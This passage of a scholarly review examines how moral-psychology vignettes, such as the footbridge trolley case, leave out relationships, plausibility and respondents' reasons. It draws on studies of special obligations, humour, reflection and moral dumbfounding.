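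The researchers then recruited another 1,320 Americans and told them nothing about these functions. They randomly assigned each person one of ten relationships and asked how wrong twelve everyday acts would be within it, from 0 to 100. The acts included three violations of each function. One participant might rate an employee who refuses a boss's reasonable order, and another might rate someone who keeps checking a phone while a romantic partner tells a sad story.

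The first group's expectations of a relationship predicted how harshly the second group judged acts within it. A model combining these expectations with how likely people thought each act was in real life and how narrowly it offended against a single function accounted for 63% of the variance in mean wrongness ratings. Expectations alone accounted for 30%, and likelihood alone for 8%. Genetic relatedness, social closeness and interdependence did not significantly predict the ratings.

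Some of this success is unsurprising. Expectations matched moral judgements most closely for mating, where relationships with similar expectations also tended to have similar judgements of violations (a correlation of 0.69). People expect sex between romantic partners and not between colleagues, so naturally they judged refusing it to be more wrong between partners. The correlation was 0.50 for care and 0.29 for hierarchy, and it was not significant for reciprocity. Earp and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings didn't differ dramatically from one relationship to another, probably because the acts were so mild.

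The characters in this study are still nearly as anonymous as the man in the footbridge case. The researchers varied the sex of parents, but not anyone's race, religion, politics, age or class. Adding a single phrase such as "their boss" changed the verdicts.

### The same refusal from a stranger and from a mother

Suppose a woman on a hot railway platform has a full bottle of water. A six-year-old boy tells her he is thirsty and asks for some, and she says no. One group of respondents reads that the two have never met, while the other reads that she is his mother.

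If she and the boy are strangers, respondents can appeal only to what she owes anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* calls the duties we owe to all persons simply as persons "natural duties". She would lose little by sharing the water, so many respondents will think her mean. But she can reasonably assume that somebody else is looking after him and that his parents may not want him taking drinks from people he doesn't know.

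Describing her as the boy's mother removes both excuses and adds special obligations, which a person owes only to some people. She has to make sure he gets enough to drink every day, whether or not he asks. The other passengers leave it to her because she is his mother, so if she refuses, he may get nothing. She is also partly responsible for his thirst, since it was her job to bring him something to drink.

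But a mother has authority that a stranger lacks. She may know that he has just finished a carton of juice, or that he mustn't drink before an operation. A respondent who assumes she has such a reason could judge her *less* harshly than the stranger. The added word can therefore raise or lower the rating, depending on which duties and permissions the respondent has in mind, and researchers can't tell from the rating which those were.

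Experiments on similar cases mostly find that the duties carry more weight. In *Young children's moral judgments depend on the social relationship between agents*, Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2021) had pairs of children decide whether a character would help someone when helping required a sacrifice, such as giving up her water. Six-year-olds expected a parent to help her child more than they expected a child to help a peer, and they more often gave reasons like "She has to help" in the parent's case. But this comparison also changes the helper's age, since the parent is an adult and the peer is a child, whereas the platform case changes only the relationship.

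In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) found that people judged adult characters more harshly for neglecting a relative than for neglecting a stranger. People also thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, presumably because helping relatives is expected. But they thought worse of someone who helped a stranger *instead of* a relative than of someone who did the opposite. A survey confined to strangers could not have found this pattern. In the platform case, a woman who gives her water to a child she doesn't know earns some credit, but she loses it if her own child goes thirsty as a result.

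### When the respondent is involved

These studies all asked for third-party judgements, but *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) made the respondent the victim. In its first study, 454 Chinese adults imagined eight wrongs done to them by their parents, superiors, colleagues or a salesperson. In one story, you do 80% of a paid job and the other person gives you only half of the money.

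Participants judged these wrongs mildest when the parents committed them and worst when the salesperson did. The average difference was probably between 0.3 and 1 point on a seven-point scale. Based on the published test statistic, the relationship explained 5 or 6% of the variation in ratings. The parents' wrongs may have seemed milder because families often pool their money, so an equal split doesn't look like cheating.

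A later study in the same paper compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants. The relationship mattered more to the Chinese participants, who were stricter than the Americans with superiors, colleagues and salespeople but more lenient with parents. These details need some caution because the paper prints the same confidence interval for two studies that used different rating scales, so at least one must be a mistake. Nobody in these studies judged as an onlooker, so the studies can't show whether being the victim changed anyone's verdict.

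Some evidence suggests that a personal tie affects what people would do more than what they call acceptable. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment by Tassy and colleagues (2013), who told participants that the person to be sacrificed was either a family member or a stranger. This information influenced their choice of action more than their moral judgement. A survey that asks only whether the sacrifice is acceptable could miss most of the effect.

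Relationships may also change how people use the other details in a story. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of when people consider a wrongdoer's intentions, and holds that signs that a harm was unintended carry more weight for a relative than for a stranger. If this is right, researchers can't measure how much intention matters among strangers and assume that it matters equally within families.

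### Circumstances and history

Verdicts can shift a great deal even when everyone stays anonymous. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 50 variants of each of six acts, including stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest, and asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about each. They deliberately kept the variants impersonal, so that participants would judge other people's actions and not their own decisions. Responses to the same act still differed enough for a computer program to sort the variants into distinct groups. In one variant, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night, and 59% of the responses supported him. (A language model that listed the features of this case included "armed attacker", although the only weapon in the sentence is the farmer's. Models fill in missing details too.)

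A longer story doesn't necessarily contain more about the people in it. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* gave some of its 334 psychology students the full stories and others only the questions at the end. The stories didn't change how appropriate students thought the sacrifice was, but made them more willing to say they would carry it out, partly because the action seemed more plausible. However, the footbridge question alone already mentioned the stranger, his large body and the five workmen, and the full story added nothing about who they were.

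Researchers have done much less to restore people's histories. Most short cases start at the moment of choice, so nobody in them owes anyone a favour or has a promise to keep. Suppose the large man on the footbridge had sabotaged the trolley's brakes. Some respondents who would never push an innocent stranger might well push him, for a reason that is absent from the standard case. Or suppose the woman on the platform had already handed the boy two bottles, and he had poured both over another child. Her refusal would then look more like discipline than meanness. Earlier harm also changed what people chose in experiments with electric shocks.

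### The case for leaving people out

Defenders of short cases can reply that they leave out identities and relationships on purpose. Moral philosophers have often wanted principles that don't depend on who is involved, and Hester and Gray trace the anonymous characters of moral psychology back to this ideal. Kant tells us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws, and Bentham measures right and wrong by the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Foot was asking whether injuring someone is worse than failing to help, and her example would have tested family loyalty instead if the man on the side track had been the reader's brother.

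Leaving out identity may also keep out prejudice. We would think badly of a judge whose sentences depended on the defendant's race, and a vignette that doesn't mention race gives respondents one less opportunity to do the same. Hester and Gray contrast asking about "shooting someone" with asking about "a White police officer shooting a Black suspect". Many people will answer the second question according to their politics, so the first is better for a researcher who wants to know what they think about killing.

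This is a good defence of Foot's argument, and of surveys about what we owe to people in general. But omitting personal details is an unreliable way to keep prejudice out. If readers of a story about a stabbing imagine a young Black man, their prejudices still affect their verdicts, and the researcher can't see it. It would be safer to vary the character's race at random and check whether the verdicts change.

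An impartial person can still take relationships into account. The rule "Parents must feed their children" requires each parent to favour her own children, but it applies to every parent alike, and a judge can enforce it without favouring anybody. Impartiality does rule out going easy on a particular mother because she is a friend. Even utilitarians, who count everyone's welfare equally, have reason to make some room for parents' duties, and Chappell and Meissner (2023) explore how far they can do so in *The special obligations objection*. A survey that removes all relationships therefore leaves out part of what an impartial person would consider.

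### Details that matter and details that bias

Whether a detail belongs in a vignette depends on how it affects the verdict. Some details are morally relevant, which means they give a reason that a respondent could properly cite to justify the verdict. Most people would count the fact that the woman is the boy's mother as relevant. Other details only bias the verdict, changing it without giving a reason for it. The shape of the woman's nose would be a biasing detail if it led respondents to judge her more harshly.

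Researchers can't list relevant and biasing details in advance, because the same characteristic may be relevant in one case and biasing in another. A defendant's race is no reason for a longer sentence. But it makes a moral difference whether a Black man uses a racial slur to a Black friend or a white stranger uses it to him, because the slur's effect depends partly on the race of the speaker and listener. Similarly, age excuses a small child who undresses in the park, but doubting an accused man's story because he is 70 would be prejudice.

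Survey data can't distinguish moral sensitivity from bias either. In an invented example, respondents rate the stranger's refusal at 50 out of 100 for wrongness and the mother's at 65. In another study, they rate a white man's act at 50 and a Black man's identical act at 65. Both effects are 15 points, and with similar samples they would be equally significant. A researcher who reports the first as moral sensitivity and the second as racism is probably right, but she can't base that distinction on the ratings.

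Earp and colleagues predict verdicts from what people think relationships should be like, and their method doesn't depend on whether people are right about this. In a society where most people thought wives should obey their husbands, respondents would presumably rate a wife's disobedience as very wrong, and the model could fit just as well. Earp and colleagues mention research in which American wives felt a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives felt the reverse. A good model would predict both groups' verdicts without showing which group was right.

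Researchers could better separate the details that people endorse from the ones that influence them against their will by showing both versions to the same person and asking whether the difference in her ratings was justified. Most people would presumably defend judging the mother more harshly, and far fewer would defend judging the Black man more harshly. But people can endorse a prejudice. Hester and Gray recall that white juries in the segregated American South often acquitted white men who had killed Black men to intimidate others. Some of those jurors would surely have said that the victim's race made a difference and that it should have.

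People can dispute whether the mother on the platform should be judged differently from a stranger. Some researchers list kinship, along with age and group membership, among the biases that distort moral appraisal. In *Families, Friends, and Special Obligations* (1998), a philosopher points out that she didn't choose to be her mother's daughter or her brother's sister, and asks why she should owe them more than anyone else. She accepts that most of us believe in such obligations, but finds it extremely hard to say what justifies them. If nothing does, respondents who judge the mother more harshly than the stranger are making a mistake, and the version about strangers is the better measure. But that version omits the most important fact in the case if parents do owe their children more.

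## Whether respondents believe the case and take it seriously

Respondents fill in details that a vignette leaves out and reject some that it states. The footbridge case says that the large man's body will stop the trolley and that the five workmen will live. When Bauman and colleagues present the case in class, students often scoff at the idea that one man's body could stop a train. They ask whether the workmen really have nowhere to go, and how anyone could be sure of all this in time to act. Survey researchers usually don't find out about such objections.

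### Private probabilities

*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 people in total. Even when participants were told that an action would have a particular outcome, they substituted their own estimate of how likely it was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements.

In the first study of *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020), 84 people read 18 dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. For each dilemma, they chose the morally better option and estimated how likely the five were to survive and the one to die, both if they killed him and if they didn't. People were more willing to kill the one when they thought it would probably work, whether the killing was hands-on or more distant.

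These results are correlations, so the influence might run the other way. Someone who has refused to push the man may then decide that pushing him wouldn't have worked. Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, avoided this problem by varying the plausibility themselves. In two experiments with 417 people, they used a plausible and an implausible version of each dilemma, with the same actions and stated consequences. The implausible versions produced more deontological judgements, meaning judgements that follow a rule such as the ban on killing even when breaking it would save more people. Respondents may have calculated that the sacrifice probably wouldn't work, or they may have resented a story that left them implausibly few options and refused to accept its premise.

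### A worked example

Suppose a respondent called Anna cares only about minimizing the expected number of deaths. If she believes the footbridge case as written, she should push the man. But suppose she thinks that pushing him, which will certainly kill him, has only a 30% chance of saving the workmen.

| What Anna believes | Expected deaths if she pushes | Expected deaths if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
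| Everything in the text | 1 | 5 |
| The five have a 30% chance if she pushes | 1 + (0.7 × 5) = 4.5 | 5 |
| The same, but they also have a 20% chance of escaping if she doesn't | 4.5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

Anna's first doubt alone leaves pushing the better option, but reduces its advantage from four lives to half a life. The advantage would disappear if she thought pushing had only a 20% chance of saving the workmen. If she also thinks the workmen might jump clear without her help, not pushing becomes the better option. Anna then answers no, and a researcher may conclude that she puts a rule against killing above the number of lives, although she considered only the number of lives.

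Most people probably don't reason as strictly as Anna, but doubt can change their answers too. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment about a man who can foil a terrorist attack only by killing bystanders. Most participants were confident that he should kill one person to save 100, and most were confident that he shouldn't kill 99 to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two. The chapter also defines an "expected ratio", the expected number of lives saved divided by the expected number lost. As written, the footbridge case has a ratio of 5. For a respondent who gives the rescue a 30% chance, the ratio is 1.5, which is below the ratio of 2 that divided participants in the terrorism case. She could believe that it is right to kill one person to save five and still refuse to push.

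Private doubts also make it harder to compare cases. People approve of flipping the switch much more often than of pushing the man. Researchers usually look for a moral reason, such as the difference between using someone's body and harming him as a side effect, but a railway switch is also a more believable way to save five people than a falling body. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that features such as intention may affect verdicts partly by changing how likely the outcomes seem. Doubt may not explain the whole difference, since many people would presumably refuse to push the man even if they were sure it would work.

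### Trying to make the case believable

Part of the problem may be the word "will", since in everyday English "the five will survive" can mean merely that the speaker expects them to. In their second study, Shou and colleagues found that participants were less willing to kill the one person when they read that the outcomes "will" happen than when they read that the outcomes had a probability of 100%. Writing "100%" is an easy improvement, though Ryazanov and colleagues' results suggest that some readers will doubt even an explicit guarantee.

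Researchers can also ask people whether they believed the story. In two studies published in 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues let participants indicate that they hadn't found the description realistic and couldn't take it seriously. About 5% did so in one study and 12% in the other, and the researchers excluded them. Yet among those who remained, doubts about whether the action would work still affected choices. Bauman and colleagues, who discuss these studies, add that participants may be reluctant to tell a researcher that the study is absurd. They point out that most trolley studies don't check whether participants believe the story and take it seriously.

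A third approach is to tell people more. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* summarises a 2016 study by Kusev and colleagues that did this. They gave some participants complete information about the sacrifice and its consequences, and others only part of it. Participants with complete information chose the sacrifice more often and answered faster. One explanation is that the others had to guess what would happen, and some guessed that the sacrifice would fail.

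*Being blind*, a French study, suggests that extra text reduces doubt only slightly. The full stories said there was only one way to save the five people. Students who read them still rated the plausibility of the sacrifice at 3.31 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.03 among those who saw only the questions. Across both groups, the statement that there was no better alternative scored just 2.57.

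It is less clear which answers these doubts affect. In the French study, the stories changed only students' choices of action, and Carron and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2022 study of COVID-19 dilemmas. Körner and colleagues, however, report an effect on moral judgements. Perhaps some respondents read "Is it appropriate to push him?" as a question about a general rule, for which the chance of success hardly matters, while others read it as a question about what to do on this particular bridge.

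### Laughing at the footbridge

A respondent could accept every premise and still treat the case as a joke. Foot's original essay is full of jokes. She considers the driver steering towards the one man and then, if he survives, leaping off to "brain him with a crowbar". At the end she says the levity "is not meant to offend".

Bauman and colleagues tested whether people find the cases funny in a survey too. They gave 84 psychology undergraduates at a large public university either the switch case or the footbridge case, then asked whether the act was wrong. They also asked "Is this funny?", "Is this amusing?" and "Did this make you laugh?" Students could answer no, scored as 0, or choose a number from 1 ("a little") to 5 ("a lot"). The average humour score was 2.1 for the footbridge case and 1.0 for the switch case.

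According to the paper's main text, 63% of students reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge case and 33% at the switch case. The appendix gives the same percentages for students who found the cases at least a little *humorous*, which is a weaker claim, since someone can be slightly amused without laughing. The wording may also have raised the figures. Asking "Is this funny?" suggests that it might be, and in the appendix the question about wrongness refers to pushing "the fat man", although the story mentioned "a large stranger".

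Bauman and colleagues think the laughter matters for two reasons. They favour a theory of humour in which people laugh at an apparent wrong when it seems harmless, for instance because it is ridiculous or impossible. So students who laugh at the man's death have probably at least partly stopped treating it as a death. People in a good mood also tend to skip over unpleasant information that might spoil their mood, so an amused respondent may pay less attention to the victim.

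But the same students judged pushing the man, the case they found funnier, much more wrong than flipping the switch, with average ratings of 3.3 and 1.4. Their amusement may have softened their verdicts, but they still saw a moral difference between the two cases.

Laughter can also be a sign of discomfort, as when people giggle at a funeral. The survey gives some evidence against this explanation, because answers to the three questions mostly rose and fell together. A student who laughed from nerves would probably say that the case made her laugh but deny that it was funny. Still, people can find the same story both funny and disturbing. In the French study, students rated their emotions before and after answering three sacrificial dilemmas, including the footbridge case. They reported more guilt afterwards and considerably more disgust, but less anger. These students worked in strict silence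 after being told that the situations were serious, whereas a lecturer who shows a cartoon trolley on a screen encourages a different reaction.

Some respondents have seen the case before. Bauman and colleagues found that 64% of 70 psychology students recognised the switch problem and 39% the footbridge problem, although their instructors hadn't discussed either. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, 85% of the most active 1% of workers knew the switch problem. Respondents who have seen a case many times may just repeat their usual answer.

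### Wrong, but no hard feelings

Bauman and colleagues argue that in implausible cases people judge an act wrong without reproaching the person who would do it, although in real moral situations the two normally go together. In ordinary life, people with strong moral convictions often feel uncomfortable having a friend, colleague or neighbour who rejects those convictions. When students disagree about the footbridge case, though, they are curious about classmates who would push, and nobody shuns or seriously reprimands them.

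In one study, 48 Mechanical Turk workers read both trolley cases and said how closely their choice was related to their core moral values. They then imagined someone with the opposite opinion in ten roles, such as their doctor, roommate or children's teacher, and rated how comfortable they would be. Among workers who found the cases relatively realistic, those who tied their choice more closely to their core values expected to be less comfortable. This relationship was not significant among the rest.

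This is suggestive, but the sample was small, and the result for the switch case only just reached statistical significance. The realism scale also included two items about whether the case was funny, so it partly measured amusement. And the respondents were rating people who disagreed with them about the case, not people who had pushed anybody. A respondent might be happy to have a roommate who would push the man in theory but be horrified by one who had done it.

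Other research indicates that a written case can provoke reproach, even if the students in Bauman and colleagues' classrooms showed little of it. *Moral Dilemmas*, by Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, reviews studies of trade-offs between "sacred values", such as human lives, which people regard as non-negotiable. Participants saw agents willing to make these trade-offs as untrustworthy and immoral, and were outraged at anyone who found the decision easy.

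### When a case feels difficult

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane distinguish genuine dilemmas from trivial trade-offs. If you have promised to meet a friend for coffee and see a child collapse in the street, stopping to help means breaking your promise, but it would be ridiculous to agonise over it. In a genuine dilemma, there are strong moral reasons against every option, and it is appropriate to feel torn. One example from the trolley literature is "Crying Baby", in which villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby begins to cry. The mother must either smother her baby or let the soldiers find and kill everyone, including the baby.

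Respondents don't seem to treat all imaginary cases as puzzles or jokes, because they react differently to serious and trivial ones. According to the studies that Demaree-Cotton and Kahane review, serious conflicts make people feel more torn than trivial trade-offs and straightforward decisions do. People also take longer to answer, are less confident, and report more negative emotions, such as fear of making the wrong choice. In a 2012 study by Krosch and colleagues, the more participants also accepted the values on the other side, the harder they found the choice and the more they expected to worry about having made a mistake.

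The slower answers and lower confidence are weak evidence of moral seriousness by themselves, because a hard crossword clue has the same effects. The fear of choosing wrongly and the link with people's own values are better evidence, since they suggest that respondents care about what each option would sacrifice. But a respondent who expects to worry about her choice may forget it once the survey ends. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane say that judging a hypothetical dilemma is rather different from facing one.

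A forced choice can hide a respondent's conflicting intuitions. Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that when a sample splits over a long-debated philosophical question, the main reason is often that individual people feel drawn to both answers. He describes the evidence as indirect and inconclusive. If his argument holds for sacrificial dilemmas, an even split could come from respondents who each hesitated, and it would look the same as a split between two confident groups.

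### Realistic cases and serious answers

One way to address disbelief is to use cases that could really happen. Bauman and colleagues asked 223 people to rate how realistic five scenarios were on a seven-point scale. The footbridge case averaged 3.5, the switch case 3.9, and Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug 4.8. A scenario about whether two men should be able to marry averaged 6.4, and one about abortion 6.5.

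Researchers have tried several ways of making sacrificial dilemmas more realistic, including virtual reality. Adding detail is not always enough. Students in the French study found the dilemmas no more realistic with the full stories than without them. Stories based on historical events have been more successful, and details such as a place and a date make a dilemma seem more real.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals faced a real sacrificial dilemma over which patients should get scarce intensive care. Markus Kneer and Ivar Hannikainen (2022), in *Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19*, compared judgements about such triage with judgements about similarly structured non-medical dilemmas. People were more willing to favour the greater number in the triage cases, and Kneer and Hannikainen attributed this to greater realism. This fits Körner and colleagues' finding that implausible cases make people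 stick to rules. But some of the difference may come from what people think doctors are allowed to do, rather than from how real the case feels. Doctors have a recognised duty to allocate treatment, and many people see refusing someone a ventilator as less bad than pushing him off a bridge.

A realistic case still doesn't guarantee an answer that is serious in Gaita's sense, one the respondent would stand behind and live by. The abortion scenario was the most realistic of Bauman and colleagues' five, but many people already have a ready-made opinion about abortion. A respondent can tick her party's usual answer in two seconds, without thinking about the frightened 19-year-old in the story. Her answer would then be what Gaita calls "mere words". An unrealistic case, on the other hand, can get a serious answer. Someone whose brother died on a railway line may find nothing funny about the footbridge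 case, and may think hard about what she could say to the large man's family.

Realism gives respondents fewer excuses not to take a case seriously. A respondent can't dismiss a triage case on the grounds that a body wouldn't stop a train, as she could with the footbridge case, and in the spring of 2020 she might have had a parent in intensive care. But a rating doesn't show how seriously a respondent took the case. A nurse who has made triage decisions, and may have spent months wondering whether she was right, could rate a policy at 5 out of 7, the same as a student who wants his course credit and may have picked 5 because he had picked 4 on the previous page.

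## Verdicts collected without reasons

Suppose that two groups of 100 people read the Magistrate case, and 70 in each group call the framing wrong. In the first group, all 70 object to the injustice. In the second, 40 object to the injustice and 30 only fear discovery. A survey that records only verdicts would show the same result for both groups. But if the researchers add that nobody will ever find out, 70 people in the first group still call the framing wrong, and only 40 in the second.

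A researcher who records only verdicts loses the reasons behind them. A respondent's reason largely determines how she will judge the next case, and it gives other people a chance to correct her. If she says that framing the man was fine because he was guilty, anyone listening can tell her that she has misread the story. Nobody would notice the misreading if she had only marked a 6 on the scale.

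Hansen, Francis and Greening's *Socratic Questionnaires* quotes a 2010 study in which Cullen asked Melbourne students about a person whose belief is true by luck. Many students answered that the person "only believes" it, which is what most philosophers would say. But many of these students explained that nobody can ever truly know anything. They would presumably have given the same answer about someone looking at her own hand, so their agreement with the philosophers was a coincidence.

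The obvious remedy is to ask people why they answered as they did. Some philosophers think this isn't enough, because only a real conversation can show what someone thinks. Some psychologists think it may not help at all, because people make up their reasons after reaching a verdict.

### Kauppinen's case for conversation

Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, begins with what philosophers mean when they write "we would say that this is wrong" or "intuitively, he doesn't know". Experimental philosophers treat such a claim as a prediction about how most people will answer when they read the case. Kauppinen thinks that the claim leaves something out, as when someone says "the City" and means New York. Spelled out, it is about how people would answer if three things were true:

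- They are competent users of the concept in question.
- They consider the case in conditions good enough for avoiding mistakes.
- Only the meaning of the words influences their answer, and not what saying those words would suggest to a listener.

He calls the answers people would give under these conditions "robust" intuitions, and says that surveys collect only "surface" intuitions.

His main example is a survey by Shaun Nichols about John, a psychopath who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked undergraduates whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and nearly 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it.

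Kauppinen would rather talk to the students. He would describe a man trying to persuade a friend to become a vegetarian, and ask whether the friend has really become convinced that eating meat is wrong if he feels no inclination to stop. A student who says no seems to have contradicted what she said about John. Kauppinen could point this out and ask in what sense she thinks John "understands". Perhaps she only meant that John knows what other people call wrong, in which case her answer doesn't count against internalism.

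Kauppinen doubts that a better questionnaire could identify who is competent with a concept, because the researcher must already have a view about its correct use, and counting answers can't supply one. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke about people who tend to forget to carry when they add large numbers. Their answers fit some strange function that isn't addition, but they mean to add, and they would accept the correction if someone showed them the mistake. A survey records their wrong sums without showing them the mistake. A researcher could go through the answers with each respondent, asking for her reasons and comparing her answer with what she says about similar cases, but Kauppinen says this would be the Socratic method and no longer a survey.

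He adds an argument about split results. If a person's answer doesn't reveal her concept, we learn nothing about concepts from the survey. If it does, the 85% and the 15% have different concepts of moral judgement and so don't disagree at all, which he finds absurd. A researcher might reply that everyone shares one concept and the minority have misapplied it. But majorities make mistakes too, so the researcher needs some other reason to side with the 85%.

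Kauppinen is writing about concepts, and not all of the argument applies to verdicts like those in the Magistrate study. A student who says the framing is wrong is doing more than showing that she knows what "wrong" means. But she can still misread the story, or give an answer she would take back once she saw what it implied, so the first half of the argument applies to her reasonably well.

The argument about split results is less convincing here. Kauppinen says that if two cultures kept giving different answers even after careful dialogue, we could infer that they had different concepts and no straightforward disagreement. But suppose an American student and a Chinese student argued at length about the innocent man and neither gave way. It would be very odd to tell them that they didn't disagree, since one of them would have let the officials frame him and the other wouldn't.

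### The experimental philosophers reply

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias, in *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, answered Kauppinen in the same issue of the journal. They agree that quick, confused answers are of little use to someone analysing a concept, but they argue that experiments can do better.

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias's most direct reply to Kauppinen is that a conversation can be an experiment. Researchers could question many people under controlled conditions, code the answers and look for patterns. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias think this would be safer than informal discussion, because a philosopher who talks to friends and students is likely to notice whatever supports her own theory. Kauppinen partly concedes this when he writes that dialogue is "never free of the danger of leading the witness". He also says that philosophers can usually rely on their own reflection, since they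 have spent years using the concepts and being corrected. That is hard to reconcile with his strictness about surveys, because a philosopher's confidence about what a student would say after a long conversation is hardly better evidence than the student's unexamined answer.

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also suggest that researchers "go conditional" and report only what people say under stated conditions, for example after passing a comprehension test. Philosophers could then argue about which conditions reveal the concept and which distort it. This answers Kauppinen's complaint that researchers can't identify competent respondents without taking sides, because the side they take becomes an explicit assumption that others can replace.

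Researchers have already tested one of the distortions he worries about. In Knobe's study, most people said that the man who adopted the profitable policy harmed the environment intentionally. The philosopher Alfred Mele suggested that they said so because they assumed nobody can be to blame for something unintentional, and predicted that they would drop this assumption when reminded of ordinary negligence. Researchers gave participants cases about drunk drivers, and nearly all of them blamed the driver for deaths that they said he hadn't caused intentionally. The participants then read cases like Knobe's and answered much as earlier participants had. This shows that a survey can test an explanation without a conversation, though it doesn't settle what produces the effect.

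Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also argue, less convincingly, that individual mistakes cancel out in a large enough sample, so only widespread confusion in one direction could produce a significant result. This is true of careless clicking but not of differing reasons, which are not random errors. If 30% of people call the framing wrong because they fear discovery, about 3,000 people in a sample of 10,000 will do so, and the researcher will have a very precise estimate that mixes their verdicts with those given for other reasons.

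Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees with the critics that surveys about whether people think moral claims can be objectively true capture first responses rather than the commitments people would endorse. But he points out that the two need not differ. If people usually give the same answer after thinking it over, the first response is an adequate substitute and easier to collect.

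### What changes when people have to explain

In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether reflection changes answers. To get people to think harder, they made some participants wait before answering, offered others money for correct answers, told others that they would have to give reasons, and used an exercise to put others in an analytical frame of mind. Across five studies with more than 1,800 people, they found that these participants made the same judgements as people in ordinary survey conditions.

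However, their cases concerned what a person knows or what a name refers to, and none was moral. Kneer and colleagues also say they tested only "thin" reflection, meaning attention and effort, not the kind of dialogue Kauppinen has in mind. A review article, *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, does find reliable links between reflection and philosophical judgement, but it concludes that the role of reflection may depend on other factors.

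Hansen and colleagues came closer to Kauppinen's proposal. In their first experiment, a research assistant chatted online with 40 people, one at a time, for an average of 48 minutes. Following a script, the assistant presented six short cases and recorded the participants' answers, then asked them to explain those answers. Finally, the assistant mentioned that some people think differently and asked how they would respond. Another 41 people answered the same questions in an ordinary survey.

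Two of the six cases were sacrificial dilemmas set in a nuclear power plant that was about to melt down. In one, participants could save the people of a nearby town through an emergency measure that would kill a worker. In the other, they had to push a foreman to his death. The remaining cases were about the colour of some painted walls and how long a game-show contestant must think before she knows an answer.

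Participants revised eight of roughly 240 answers, across 7 of the 40 conversations. Only two of the revised answers concerned the nuclear plant. In both the chats and the survey, people were more willing to use the emergency measure than to push the foreman, and the format made no significant difference.

Hansen and colleagues then dropped the nuclear cases and ran two more experiments, with 47 and 50 conversations. Some early signs that conversation affected the other answers disappeared once the researchers recruited all participants the same way and paid them equally. The evidence that conversation does not change *moral* verdicts therefore comes from 40 chats about a single pair of cases. The challenge was also very mild, since the assistant said only that others disagreed and gave no argument. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger arguments might have produced more revisions.

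People rarely changed their verdicts in the conversations, but the transcripts quite often changed what a researcher could reasonably conclude from those verdicts. One participant, who was willing to sacrifice the foreman, mentioned that she had imagined him as "a bad person", which made it easier. Nothing in the story suggested this, and a survey would have recorded her only as willing to kill one person to save many. In 14 of the 40 conversations, people changed something in the story about the walls. In 19, they explained their game-show answers by saying how long someone *would* take to reply, although the question was how long she needed to think before she knew.

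In their third experiment, Hansen and colleagues also asked participants to write down their reasons, which takes less time than a 48-minute chat. One man explained his answers about the walls by writing, "Because it was written in both texts." He had probably misunderstood the story, but nobody could ask him. When two people independently sorted the written explanations, they agreed only 56% of the time about whether a participant had misunderstood or altered a case. Collecting reasons therefore creates a new reliability problem, because somebody has to interpret them.

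### Julie and Mark

Psychologists who study moral dumbfounding have a deeper worry about asking for reasons. Dumbfounding is when someone keeps insisting that an act is wrong after running out of reasons. The best-known example comes from an unpublished 2000 manuscript by Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. Participants heard about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex while travelling abroad. The siblings use contraception, and the researchers wrote the story so that nobody comes to harm. An interviewer then challenged the reasons participants gave for objecting.

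Stanley (2019) reports that 20% of participants said at first that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and 32% said so after failing to justify the opposite view. If people had condemned the siblings because of the reasons they gave, one would expect more of them to change their minds when those reasons failed. Haidt concluded that people generally reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

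He and Björklund later described another study, in which half the participants performed a distracting task during the interview. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of course notes that discusses how far to rely on this unpublished research, the distraction made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts or make them easier to persuade. This suggests that finding a reason takes effort that reaching a verdict doesn't.

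Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, challenged this interpretation. They found that many respondents did have reasons for condemning the siblings, because they didn't believe that the act was harmless. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings will probably damage their relationship has a good reason to object, even if the story says it brought them closer. An interviewer can't refute her by replying that nobody was hurt in the story, because she doesn't accept that claim. Similarly, a vignette can't make people believe that a man's body will stop a trolley.

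Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who had no such reasons left. They found 14. Only three of them still disapproved of what the siblings did, and only one of those three was stubborn and puzzled in the way Haidt had described. The sample is too small for the exact proportion to mean much, but real dumbfounding looks a good deal rarer than the original interviews suggested.

Whether a respondent has given a reason also depends on what the interviewer counts as one. Suppose an interviewer asks Anscombe why officials may not frame an innocent man to save lives. She might answer "because he is innocent" and have nothing to add. An interviewer who accepts only harmful consequences as reasons would call her dumbfounded, although she has given the one reason she thinks matters.

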